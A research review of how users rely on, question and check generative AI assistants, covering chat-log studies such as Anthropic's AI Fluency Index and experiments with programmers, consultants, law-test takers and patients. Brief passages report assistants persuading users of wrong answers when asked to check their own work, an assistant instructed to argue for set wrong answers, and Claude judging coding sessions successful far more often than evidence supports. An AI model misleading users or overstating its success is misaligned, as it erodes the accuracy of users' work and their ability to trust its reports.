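Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with a tool that draws diagrams. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five had failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

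The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so people did respond to errors, but perhaps not enough. At that reward, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to $0.45 per use, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to $0.25. That is a drop of 20 cents, while the bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have disliked gambling, which may explain some of the gap, since both would lower the bids and shrink the differences between them.

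Silly mistakes did not discourage people much more than understandable ones. People who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen failures on complex diagrams bid $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected a larger difference because they thought a tool that fails at easy tasks would seem unpredictable.

The experiment measured how willing people were to use a tool, not how well they caught its errors. Participants were also told which attempts had failed. In ordinary use, people know only about the errors they notice, so someone who misses most of an assistant's mistakes will have little reason to start checking for them.

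### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers have proposed several causes of overreliance, and some of them should affect directive users more than questioning ones. The oldest explanation comes from research on automation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey looked at studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from automation bias, a tendency to adopt it without checking it independently. They explained both as problems of attention. People with many demands on their attention give less of it to whatever the machine seems to be handling, so they skip checks most often when they are busy.

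This can lead to two kinds of error, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by paying a wrong total from an AI-generated invoice summary. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, for example by signing a contract because the summary left out the termination fee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both occur with older automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks. The experiments above mostly test commission, so they provide little evidence of how often people overlook what an assistant leaves out.

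The tendency to accept wrong advice from software is well established in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

If divided attention is the cause, time pressure should make people follow wrong answers more often. Shaw and Nave tested this by giving some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made people much worse at solving puzzles alone (32.6% correct, compared with 46.9% without it). But those who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Some people may have run out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer, which would hide an increase. *Stuck on Suggestions* also describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

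People may also accept wrong answers because they believe the machine is more competent than they are. The Greek experiment is the best test of this because only the label changed, while the exercise and the mark stayed the same. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the teachers' view of the grader's ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash Business School that people read strictness as competence. But in the same paper, teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with their deferring to it because it seemed more able. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks, so the teachers may have adjusted their opinions to fit those marks.

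Shaw and Nave's data support the competence explanation more directly. In their first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher. This is only a correlation, but it fits an older finding, described in *Stuck on Suggestions*, that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

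If people accept wrong answers because they aren't paying attention, users who question the assistant's answers should catch more errors, because they have to think about an answer to question it. If people accept wrong answers because they think the assistant knows better, questioning should make little difference, because they will probably accept its defence of an answer for the same reason they accepted the answer.

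### Losing track of work that one only monitors

Pilots who watch an autopilot tend to be less aware of what the aircraft is doing than pilots who are flying it, and can be slow to react when something goes wrong. Users who have an assistant write a whole report may be in a similar position. They haven't seen which figures it chose between or which sources it left out, so they don't know where to look for mistakes.

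In one phase of Gor and colleagues' tournament, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer by itself. A wrong answer barred the team from that question and could reduce its score. Teams could mute the AI for the rest of the game. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal.

However, this is weak evidence for a loss of awareness. The researchers worked out the ideal moment knowing all the coming questions, whereas the teams had to see some mistakes before they could know an AI was unreliable. About 18% of the decisions came too early, by almost ten questions on average. The players were also listening closely to every question, so their attention can't have drifted the way it might for someone watching a reliable machine.

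A better test would have some people do part of a task and others only review the result, with the same errors in both cases. The subtasks in Shi and colleagues' oversight study came close to this, but the model had often already filled them in.

If people lose awareness when they monitor work instead of doing it, directive users should miss more errors than people who do some of the work themselves. Asking the assistant questions would help less than doing part of the work. A programmer who asks how a library reads dates and then writes the function by hand is still involved in the work, but one who receives a finished function and asks the assistant to explain it is reviewing both the function and the explanation.

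### Fluent text as a sign of accuracy

People often judge a speaker's knowledge by how clearly and confidently they talk, which works less well with a language model. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may remove the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make people pause. They also list trust and the sense that committing to an answer is less risky as possible causes, but their experiments can't distinguish between the three.

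Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI teammates' explanations and tested how well each one predicted which explanation a team would choose and whether the AI was right. The presence of quotation marks predicted the teams' choices with 70% accuracy, and similarity in meaning to the question did so with 66%, but neither predicted correctness well. The best predictor of correctness was how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76%), and the coherence of its reasoning was also a good predictor (72%). GPT-4o rated both of these qualities, and neither predicted the teams' choices well.

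The teams also favoured explanations that cited specific clues from the question, and those explanations were more often right. When the two AIs disagreed and a team revised its answer, the researchers judged from video recordings that the team had relied on its own knowledge about 75% of the time and on an AI's explanation only about 10% of the time.

These findings don't isolate the effect of fluency, because neither group of researchers showed people the same wrong answer in both polished and clumsy versions.

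Fluent AI text could make either style of use riskier. Directive users often ask for finished documents, and chat logs suggest that people scrutinise finished-looking outputs less. Users who ask follow-up questions read more fluent text each time. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which fluent assistance left people feeling that they understood a great deal while they learned the least. If that is typical, a user who asks for three explanations of a wrong answer might end up more convinced of it than one who reads it once.

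### Saved effort

Accepting an answer is less work than finding or checking one. If people accept wrong answers mainly to save effort, then paying them for correct answers should make them accept fewer wrong ones.

In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for a correct answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining to answer. Among people with access to AI, payment raised accuracy from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. Paid participants without AI were right 33%, 27% and 27% of the time, so payment closed about a third of the gap between them and unpaid AI users in each experiment. When participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer, those who were paid chose to see it somewhat less often.

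A payment larger than ten cents might have worked better. But money can only help people who suspect that an answer might be wrong, because those who are already convinced have no reason to put in more effort. This may be why Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and feedback had such a large effect, since it gave people a motive to check and evidence that they needed to.

Shaw and Nave also measured how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on this trait opened the chat less often and did better on the puzzles where the chat was set to give wrong answers. But once they had opened the chat, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. Their advantage may have come mostly from solving puzzles before asking the chat or without asking it. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test did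 reject more of the wrong answers they saw, which suggests that once people see an answer, reasoning ability matters more than enjoying thinking.

The wish to save effort leads people both to delegate and to skip checks, which is a good reason to expect the weak version of the hypothesis to be true. It supports the strong version only if a questioning style makes people do work that could expose an error, and the amount of work needed varies greatly by task. Typing "are you sure?" takes no more effort than accepting the answer, and it gives the user only another answer from the same model to compare it with.

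## Do users who iterate also question and check more?

In the conversations Anthropic studied for the AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026), people who refined Claude's work over several turns also questioned it more often. But when Claude produced a document or a piece of code, users refined more and questioned less. Neither finding shows whether users noticed errors, because nobody recorded when Claude was wrong.

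### The AI Fluency Index

Two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, worked with Anthropic on a framework that defines 24 behaviours as signs of safe and effective AI use. Eleven of these are visible in a chat, while the rest, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers sampled 9,830 Claude.ai conversations with several exchanges each from one week in January 2026, and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark whether each of the 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation.

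The table shows seven of them. In conversations without iteration, users accepted the first response and moved on to a new task. An "artifact" is an output such as a document, app or piece of code, and 12.3% of the conversations included one.

| Behaviour | All | With iteration | Without iteration | With artifact | Without artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterates | 85.7% | – | – | 94.1% | 84.5% |
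| Clarifies the goal | 51.1% | 54.5% | 30.9% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Gives examples of good output | 41.1% | 44.4% | 21.8% | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specifies a format | 30.0% | 32.4% | 16.1% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Points out missing context | 20.3% | 22.8% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checks facts | 8.7% | not given | not given | 5.5% | 9.2% |

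In conversations with iteration, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. These conversations also contained, on average, twice as many of the ten other behaviours (2.67 compared with 1.33).

These percentages imply that users questioned Claude's reasoning in about 1,550 conversations, and that all but about 45 of those also contained iteration. But 82% of the conversations with iteration contained no questioning. Most people who iterate seem to be improving the result without openly doubting it, like the person who revised a cover letter through six rounds without questioning whether the award in it was real.

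Fact-checking was the rarest behaviour. The researchers report that iteration is associated with more of every other behaviour, but they give no separate figure for fact-checking. Users can also check a fact by asking Claude to confirm it, which is not independent verification.

### When Claude produces documents and code

Users directed Claude more in conversations with an artifact. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and give examples (13.4), and they also iterated more (9.7). But they were less likely to question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points), check facts (3.7) or point out missing context (5.2).

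These behaviours were uncommon to begin with, so small absolute drops are larger in relative terms. Fact-checking fell by two fifths, pointing out missing context by a quarter and questioning by a fifth. The sample included 1,209 artifact conversations, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three drops.

Users questioned the model in 13% of the artifact conversations, nearly all of which included iteration. If questioning depended only on whether people iterated, the figure would have been about 17%. People can iterate more while questioning less, so a high rate of iteration is poor evidence that users are looking for mistakes.

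Anthropic's researchers suggest three explanations. People may assume polished work is finished and so don't question it, which would be the most worrying explanation. Accuracy may also matter less in these tasks, since someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking for a legal analysis. Or people may be testing the work outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

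The last explanation seems likely for code, because running a program is often easier than asking Claude to justify it. It would also reverse the practical meaning of the result, since running the program verifies it independently, unlike asking Claude about its reasoning. Users may also point out missing context less often because they explain their goal and supply examples at the start, so Claude lacks less context.

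The researchers note that the pattern fits Anthropic's separate experiment on coding skills, in which programmers learned an unfamiliar library. But the Index data can't show how much of the drop comes from misplaced trust in polished work.

### Does iteration lead to questioning?

Iteration and questioning occur together partly because their definitions overlap. A user who writes "step three doesn't follow, please redo it" is both questioning Claude's reasoning and refining the work.

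Longer conversations also give users more chances to show any behavior, including questioning. Suppose a user has a 3.2% chance of questioning any one reply, in any kind of conversation. The chance that they question at least one reply is then 3.2% in a conversation with one reply and 1 − 0.968⁶, or 17.7%, in a conversation with six. This is almost exactly the gap in the Index, even though the users in this example are equally critical. The Index does not give the lengths of conversations with and without iteration, so this explanation remains possible. It fits the artifact conversations less well, because they had more iteration and less questioning, unless they were unusually short.

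Task complexity may also matter. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* asks whether complex tasks might require both more iteration and more of the other behaviours. Building a tax model takes more rounds than writing a limerick and gives the user more to question.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a larger study, avoids the problem of length by counting replies instead of conversations. It used a model to label what users wrote immediately after an assistant's answer. The chats came from two public collections and were mostly with ChatGPT, but also with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The labels separated checking, such as asking "what is your source?", from challenging, which means disputing the answer or proposing a correction. Of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it.

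This rate is higher than the Index's 15.8%, although a whole conversation offers more chances for questioning than a single reply. The difference probably reflects broader definitions and different users, so neither figure should be taken as the rate at which people question AI.

Biswas and Lin also found that scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. People who had just questioned one answer seemed more likely to question the next, but this tendency became much smaller once the researchers accounted for overall differences between conversations. That fits a common cause, such as a sceptical user or a contentious task, better than the idea that iterating gradually makes people more critical.

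The Index also excludes the most directive users, who gave one instruction, took the answer and left, because its researchers included only conversations with several exchanges. It therefore only compares people who iterated with people who stayed in the chat for something else. The excluded group may be large. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that 63% of 100,000 sampled ChatGPT conversations contained only one message from the user. The sample came from WildChat, a public collection whose users traded their chats for free access.

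Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards early adopters, that it covers one week on one platform, and that labelling each behaviour only as present or absent loses detail. With these labels, one "are you sure?" counts the same as ten detailed objections. They call their findings correlations and plan to study whether encouraging iteration makes people evaluate answers more critically.

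### Checks outside the chat

People who check an answer properly often leave the chat to do it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on using chatbots to search for information, recorded which web pages people visited while answering six questions. It found that 82 participants consulted pages not produced by AI for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants used these pages to check facts more often than they used the chatbot or its AI-generated links. Chat logs alone would not have shown this most common kind of check, or the sharp split between the two groups.

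*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, and one method they described was comparing it with other online sources. This is compatible with the Index's 8.7% for fact-checking, because someone who looks up one answer in twenty can truthfully say they check some of the time, and most of those searches would happen in another browser tab, outside the conversation.

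Assistants don't always make their answers easy to check. In the chats that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. The collections may have lost some links that users saw. Still, when an answer mentions "official guidance" without identifying it, the user has to find it, and asking the assistant about it is quicker.

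### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe real tasks they had done with it. For each of the 936 examples, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task, and in their ability to evaluate the result. They reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples.

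People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while people who were more confident in themselves were more likely to. These associations held after the researchers accounted for the type of task, participants' age, gender and occupation, their general trust in AI, and how much they tended to reflect on their work.

Participants' written answers are more useful for separating iteration from verification. In about 36% of them (114 of 319), participants described comparing AI output with outside sources, and in 23 they described checking the sources the AI cited. In another 125, they described testing the output against objective criteria, such as whether a web application ran without errors. But in 30, they described writing or revising prompts. One woman, for example, took care to describe the picture she wanted for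 her website. All of this counted as critical thinking, so the 59% includes people who wrote a careful prompt but never checked the output for errors.

The survey also depends on people's ability to recall and recognise their own critical thinking. Lee and colleagues introduced critical thinking with examples, such as verifying the accuracy of code, which may have prompted participants to report more of this kind of thinking. Nobody examined the outputs for mistakes. Someone who trusts an AI to alphabetise a list may also be sensible not to check it.

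The link between confidence and less scrutiny is still believable, because Shaw and Nave found something similar in their puzzle experiment, where people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. The link supports the weak version of the hypothesis if people who trust the AI also delegate more, but the survey did not measure whether they do. It also did not assign people to a style of use, so it can't show that delegating makes them less critical.

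### Experienced users and success

In the Economic Index's February 2026 data, long-standing users were less directive than newer ones, and Claude rated their conversations successful more often, by 3 to 5 percentage points depending on the controls. This might suggest that less directive use leads to better results, if experienced users have learned to iterate because it works.

The two groups differed in other ways. Experienced users were 7 points more likely to be using Claude for work. According to Anthropic, the schooling needed to understand users' prompts rose by almost a year for each year since they signed up. The tasks with the most experienced users included AI research and startup fundraising, while the least experienced users more often wrote haikus or checked sports scores. Comparing people within the same narrow task accounts for some of these differences, but it doesn't correct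 for users who left after getting poor answers.

Claude decided which conversations were successful, so even in a perfectly controlled comparison, a conversation could count as a success despite containing an error that both Claude and the user missed.

Suppose two groups each have 100 conversations, and 20 in each group contain a mistake that Claude misses again when reviewing the conversation. New users point out 5 of the mistakes, and experienced users point out 12. If Claude marks a conversation as failed whenever the user objects, experienced users have a lower success rate than new users (88% versus 95%) even though they caught more mistakes. If Claude instead corrects each mistake after the objection and marks the conversation as successful, both groups score 100%, and the success rate doesn't show that experienced users caught more.

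Something like this may explain an odd result in a second WildChat study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which used AI models to rate users' skill and look for failures in about 21,000 conversations. The models found failures in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations and 24% of the least fluent users'. But only 22% of the failures in the most fluent group were "invisible", meaning the user gave no sign of a problem, compared with 86% in the least fluent group.

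The gap in invisible failures is smaller when measured as a share of all conversations. They occurred in roughly 14% of conversations for the most fluent users and 21% for the least fluent. Fluent users brought harder tasks, which accounts for some of their extra failures, but fluency still predicted both success and visible failure in a model that controlled for task complexity and the number of turns.

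The labels are partly circular, though. The annotating model treated refining and critically assessing answers as signs of fluency, and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence. A user who complains about an answer is therefore more likely to be labeled fluent, and the complaint also makes the failure visible. Complaints may also have helped the models detect failures, since user frustration and correction were among the signs they used. Part of the difference between 64% and 24% could come from fluent users reporting failures that went unrecorded for other users.

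An invisible failure doesn't prove that the user missed the error, since someone who spots a bad answer may close the window without saying so. In their larger sample, Potts and Sudhof classified 79% of failures as invisible, but only 50% of those in conversations with more than one user message.

Programming offers firmer evidence of success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, and counts a session as a "verified success" only if strong evidence, such as passing tests or work committed to a project, supports Claude's judgement that it succeeded. Sessions with users rated as novices at the task met this standard 15% of the time, although Claude judged 77% of them at least partly successful. For users rated intermediate or above, the figures were 28–33% and 91–92%.

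Most of the sessions without strong evidence may still have gone well, since many useful tasks don't end in a test. But the gap between 15% and 77% shows how much the result depends on the definition of success. Claude also rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so a habit of catching errors would itself have raised a user's expertise rating.

Each prompt from these experts led Claude to take about 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices. Among people who use Claude for chat, more experienced users tend to be less directive, but in Claude Code, people with more expertise in the task tend to hand over more work per instruction. A person's style of use is therefore an unreliable guide to how well they can judge the result.

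### How far can Claude's labels be trusted?

Nearly all the log studies use an AI model to classify what users did. Anthropic's researchers found that the Fluency Index results were stable across the days of the week and across six languages, and most behaviours varied by no more than 5 points between days. This consistency doesn't show that the classifications are accurate, because a model that mislabels polite clarification as doubt would probably do so every day.

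A person reviewed 200 replies that Biswas and Lin's model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. The reviewer did not look for checks and challenges that the model had missed, so the true rate of scrutiny could be higher than 28.7%.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which outside researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. A badly worded question could lead Claude to miscategorize conversations, and such mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying chats. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions, according to an appendix to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

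Another risk, according to the appendix, is that a model forced to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. The Fluency Index avoids the worst of this because Claude could mark a behaviour as absent. But even a human reader often can't tell whether a message like "hmm, can you explain that?" expresses doubt or curiosity, and that is the difference between questioning and seeking to learn.

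### Skill in use and skill in growth

Even perfect labels would describe only what people did during the conversation. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that logs are much better at showing people use the skills they already have than at showing whether those skills grow. Measuring growth requires testing what someone can do without AI before and after a period of use:

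ΔK = K₁ − K₀

K₀ is the person's unassisted ability at the start, and K₁ is their unassisted ability later, including what they remember and can apply to new problems. A conversation log contains the work that the person and the AI produced together, not K₀ or K₁. That work can improve while the person's own ability stays the same or declines.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks Claude about depreciation every week for a year. In the logs, her questions might become more precise and her conversations more successful. She may have learned enough to notice when Claude applies the wrong rate, or she may just have learned how to phrase her requests. To find out which, we would have to test her without Claude.

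The tenure results are even further from such a test, because they compare different people who signed up at different times. In the pilot, a team at Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of about 250,000 conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. But these users varied in how much they understood and learned from what Claude produced.

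Fan proposes linking students' chat logs, with their consent, to tests taken without AI, some immediately and some after a delay. None of the research Fan reviewed on general-purpose assistants has done this at a meaningful scale. Adding answers with deliberate errors to those tests would also show whether students who asked for explanations had become better at spotting mistakes than students who had delegated their work.

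## Do users who question the assistant end up with fewer errors?

A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that assigned people to either instruct an assistant or question it, then counted how many planted errors each group caught. This is the main gap in the evidence. A few studies record both how people used an assistant and whether their work was right, but the participants chose their own style. In these studies, people who trusted the assistant less or did more of the work themselves often made fewer mistakes, but those who talked to it more did not reliably do better.

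### The closest experiments

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closest to addressing this question. It compared conversations of up to five minutes with one-line hints, and the conversations changed people's minds much more often.

Talking to the assistant did not help people work out that it was unreliable. Across the experiments, participants who learned after each question whether they had been right followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Participants without that feedback did so 38% and 48% of the time, respectively. Discussion did have one advantage over hints among people who were already confident in their first answer. The assistant was more persuasive in discussion when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a wrong answer, and hints showed no such pattern.

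However, the study did not test the effect of questioning the assistant. The researchers assigned the conversation, but participants chose how to use it, so some may have argued for five minutes while others mostly listened. The researchers also instructed the assistant to argue for a set answer, whereas an ordinary assistant might back down when challenged.

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 24 participants answered questions about short videos and judged an AI's responses. For 13 of them, the researchers deliberately made some responses wrong. After each video, participants said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar video, use it and check the output independently, or delegate fully. The researchers assigned the version of the interface, but participants chose how much to delegate, so the experiment can't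 show how delegating affects people's ability to find errors.

### Programmers who trusted the assistant less

The best-known evidence that sceptical users do better is several years old. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 33 programmers, mostly students, access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while another 14 worked without it. They assigned access at random, but the programmers who had it chose how to prompt it. Everyone could search the web.

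On four of the five tasks, a smaller share of people with the assistant wrote secure code than of people without it. For example, 21% of those with the assistant wrote a secure encryption function, compared with 43% of those without it. Across all five tasks, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for experience and security training (p = 0.056).

Among the people with the assistant, those who wrote secure code reported trusting it less. On a task about keeping a program's file access inside one folder, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those who wrote insecure code. On a task about signing messages, the averages were 1.0 and 3.5. These gaps are weak evidence because only about four people wrote a secure answer to the folder task and one to the signing task. The difference went in the same direction on every task, which is somewhat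 more reassuring.

A bigger problem is that participants rated their trust after finishing. Someone who noticed that the assistant had left a security hole would have had good reason to rate it lower, so catching the error could have caused the distrust rather than the reverse.

How people reworked the code is more informative. Of the secure answers, 87% differed significantly from anything the assistant had produced. Participants made 4.6 requests per task on average, and those who supplied their own helper functions tended to get safer code. But secure answers were much less likely than accepted answers in general to involve feeding the assistant's last output back to it as the next prompt. One participant did this repeatedly on the signing task but never reconsidered the library the assistant had picked, so repeated prompting does not always involve questioning the assistant's work.

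In Perry and colleagues' study of Codex, only 1% of prompts were questions, and about 4% of users asked one. Codex was built to complete code and wasn't designed for conversation. The study links secure code to low trust and heavy editing, but too few users asked questions to show whether asking Codex to justify its choices would have helped.

It also describes a case in which independent verification missed an error. A participant received a signing function that wouldn't run, worked out from the error messages which library was missing, wrote tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. The function signed messages correctly but was insecure, and the tests only checked whether it worked.

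### Consultants on a task built to defeat the model

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2023, reports an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 758 participants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

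On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who had it worked about 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The researchers designed another task, a business case, so that the model would tend to get it wrong. Solving it required combining spreadsheet figures with comments from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

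The researchers assigned access to GPT-4, not a style of using it. The result shows that capable professionals can do worse with an assistant than without one when the assistant is wrong, and that an introduction to prompting doesn't prevent this. Learning about the effect of style requires looking at how individual consultants worked.

Steven Randazzo and colleagues did this for more than 200 of the firm's consultants, apparently on the same business case. They describe three styles, which the consultants chose themselves. The shares below come from *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, published by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

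| Style | Share | How they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Automators | 27% | Put all the data into one or two prompts and accepted the result with few or no changes |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Went back and forth with the AI throughout, extending, checking and disputing its outputs |
| Centaurs | 14% | Did the analysis themselves and asked the AI for background, methods or help with wording |

Self-Automators are a very clear case of directive use, and 44% of them changed nothing in the AI's output. Cyborgs both iterated and questioned, but Centaurs were the most accurate group, which suggests that conversation with the assistant is not what protects people from its errors. Writing in Fortune (2026), the researchers add that the AI sometimes persuaded Cyborgs of a wrong answer when they asked it to check its own work.

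Centaurs also come closest to learning-oriented use. One asked how to calculate the growth rate of a market between two years, received a formula, and did the calculation in Excel. A mistake in the formula could still have misled that consultant, but the assistant could not have misread the data because it did not do the calculation.

The Centaurs may have done well because they relied less on the AI. Most consultants could do the task and the model couldn't, so anyone who mostly ignored the AI should have scored close to 84.5%, the score of the group without it, whether or not their questions taught them anything. On a task where the model is better than its users, ignoring it could easily produce more errors. There were also only about 30 Centaurs, and people who already knew how to do the analysis were presumably more willing to do it themselves.

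### When most people pasted in the question

Law school admission questions are a useful contrast because the model was better at them than most people. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 of these questions using ChatGPT-4o. Participants had to send at least one prompt per question and could send more, so they largely chose how to use the model.

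Participants averaged 12.98 correct answers, compared with 13.65 for ChatGPT alone over 100 runs and 9.45 for people without AI in an earlier study. On average, participants would have scored slightly higher by accepting all the answers ChatGPT gave when working alone. Just over half of them (55%) beat ChatGPT's average, but its answers vary from run to run, so a similar share might well have beaten it by copying every answer.

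Aalto University's release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, says that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. The researchers collected 11,944 prompts, about 2.4 per question, but roughly three quarters were copies of the question text, and some people may have pasted a question and its answer options separately. Removing the copies left 3,074 prompts, or about six for every ten questions, and even these included greetings, so follow-up questions must have been fairly rare.

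Participants thought they got 16.5 questions right, about 3.5 more than they actually did. Fernandes and colleagues then ran a second study with its own comparison group and promised participants extra money for judging their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

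In the second study, people overrated themselves by almost the same amount with and without ChatGPT, so the result gives no reason to blame it for their overconfidence. They were also equally poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. If you picked one right and one wrong answer from the same person, they would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where guessing would give 50%. People who can't tell which answers are doubtful will have trouble knowing which to question.

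Fernandes and colleagues also sorted participants in the first study by how they said they had used ChatGPT, and concluded that style of use had little effect on performance. The 59% who relied on it heavily averaged 13.0, and the 13% who treated it as a partner averaged 13.1. The reported average for the 22% who used it only to check their own answers is 10.5, which would mean that the most independent users made the most errors. But the averages for all the groups don't combine to give the overall 12.98. If the other figures are right, the independent users must have averaged about 12.7, almost the same as the other two groups.

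Robin Welsch, who led the research, suggests that requiring people to send several prompts might help them judge their own performance. This is worth testing, but someone can send three prompts about a logic puzzle without doubting any of the answers.

### Patients who did worse than the model alone

A longer conversation can also make the assistant's advice worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to decide how urgently to seek care and name conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. People with a model chose how to talk to it.

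When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the level of care about as well as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

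In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, and many users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more later in just seven of those. The model error rate, meaning the share of conversations in which no relevant condition came up, rose from about 5% to about 31% when people did the asking.

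Users discarded many of the correct suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything on the final lists came from the models, users dropped roughly 44% of the wrong suggestions and 32% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.3, which means users distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

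Engaging with the model sometimes led to worse answers. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. Several users asked closed questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully say. But some users steered the model away from a mistake, and one held back a symptom to test its suggestions.

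These models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, though not necessarily to do better with real users. A model that asks better questions about symptoms could remove much of the first loss. The study also doesn't compare patients who questioned the model with those who accepted its first reply, so it can't show which approach worked better. It does show that having a conversation with the model doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

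### Why the comparisons can mislead

If researchers found that people who question an assistant catch more of its errors, at least three things could explain the result even if questioning had no effect.

Experts may both question the assistant more often and notice more of its errors. In a hypothetical population, half of users are experts, who catch 60% of errors, and half are novices, who catch 20%, whether or not they question the assistant. If 70% of the experts and 30% of the novices question it, then questioners catch 48% of errors and other users catch 32%, a 16-point difference due entirely to expertise.

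In a study by Perry and colleagues, programmers with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs on an encryption task and 7% on a database task, while those without it copied 22% and 25%. Programmers who changed the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how varied its outputs are, wrote insecure encryption code much less often than those who didn't (20% against 70%). The setting itself may have helped, but the researchers note that people who are comfortable adjusting such tools might write safer code anyway.

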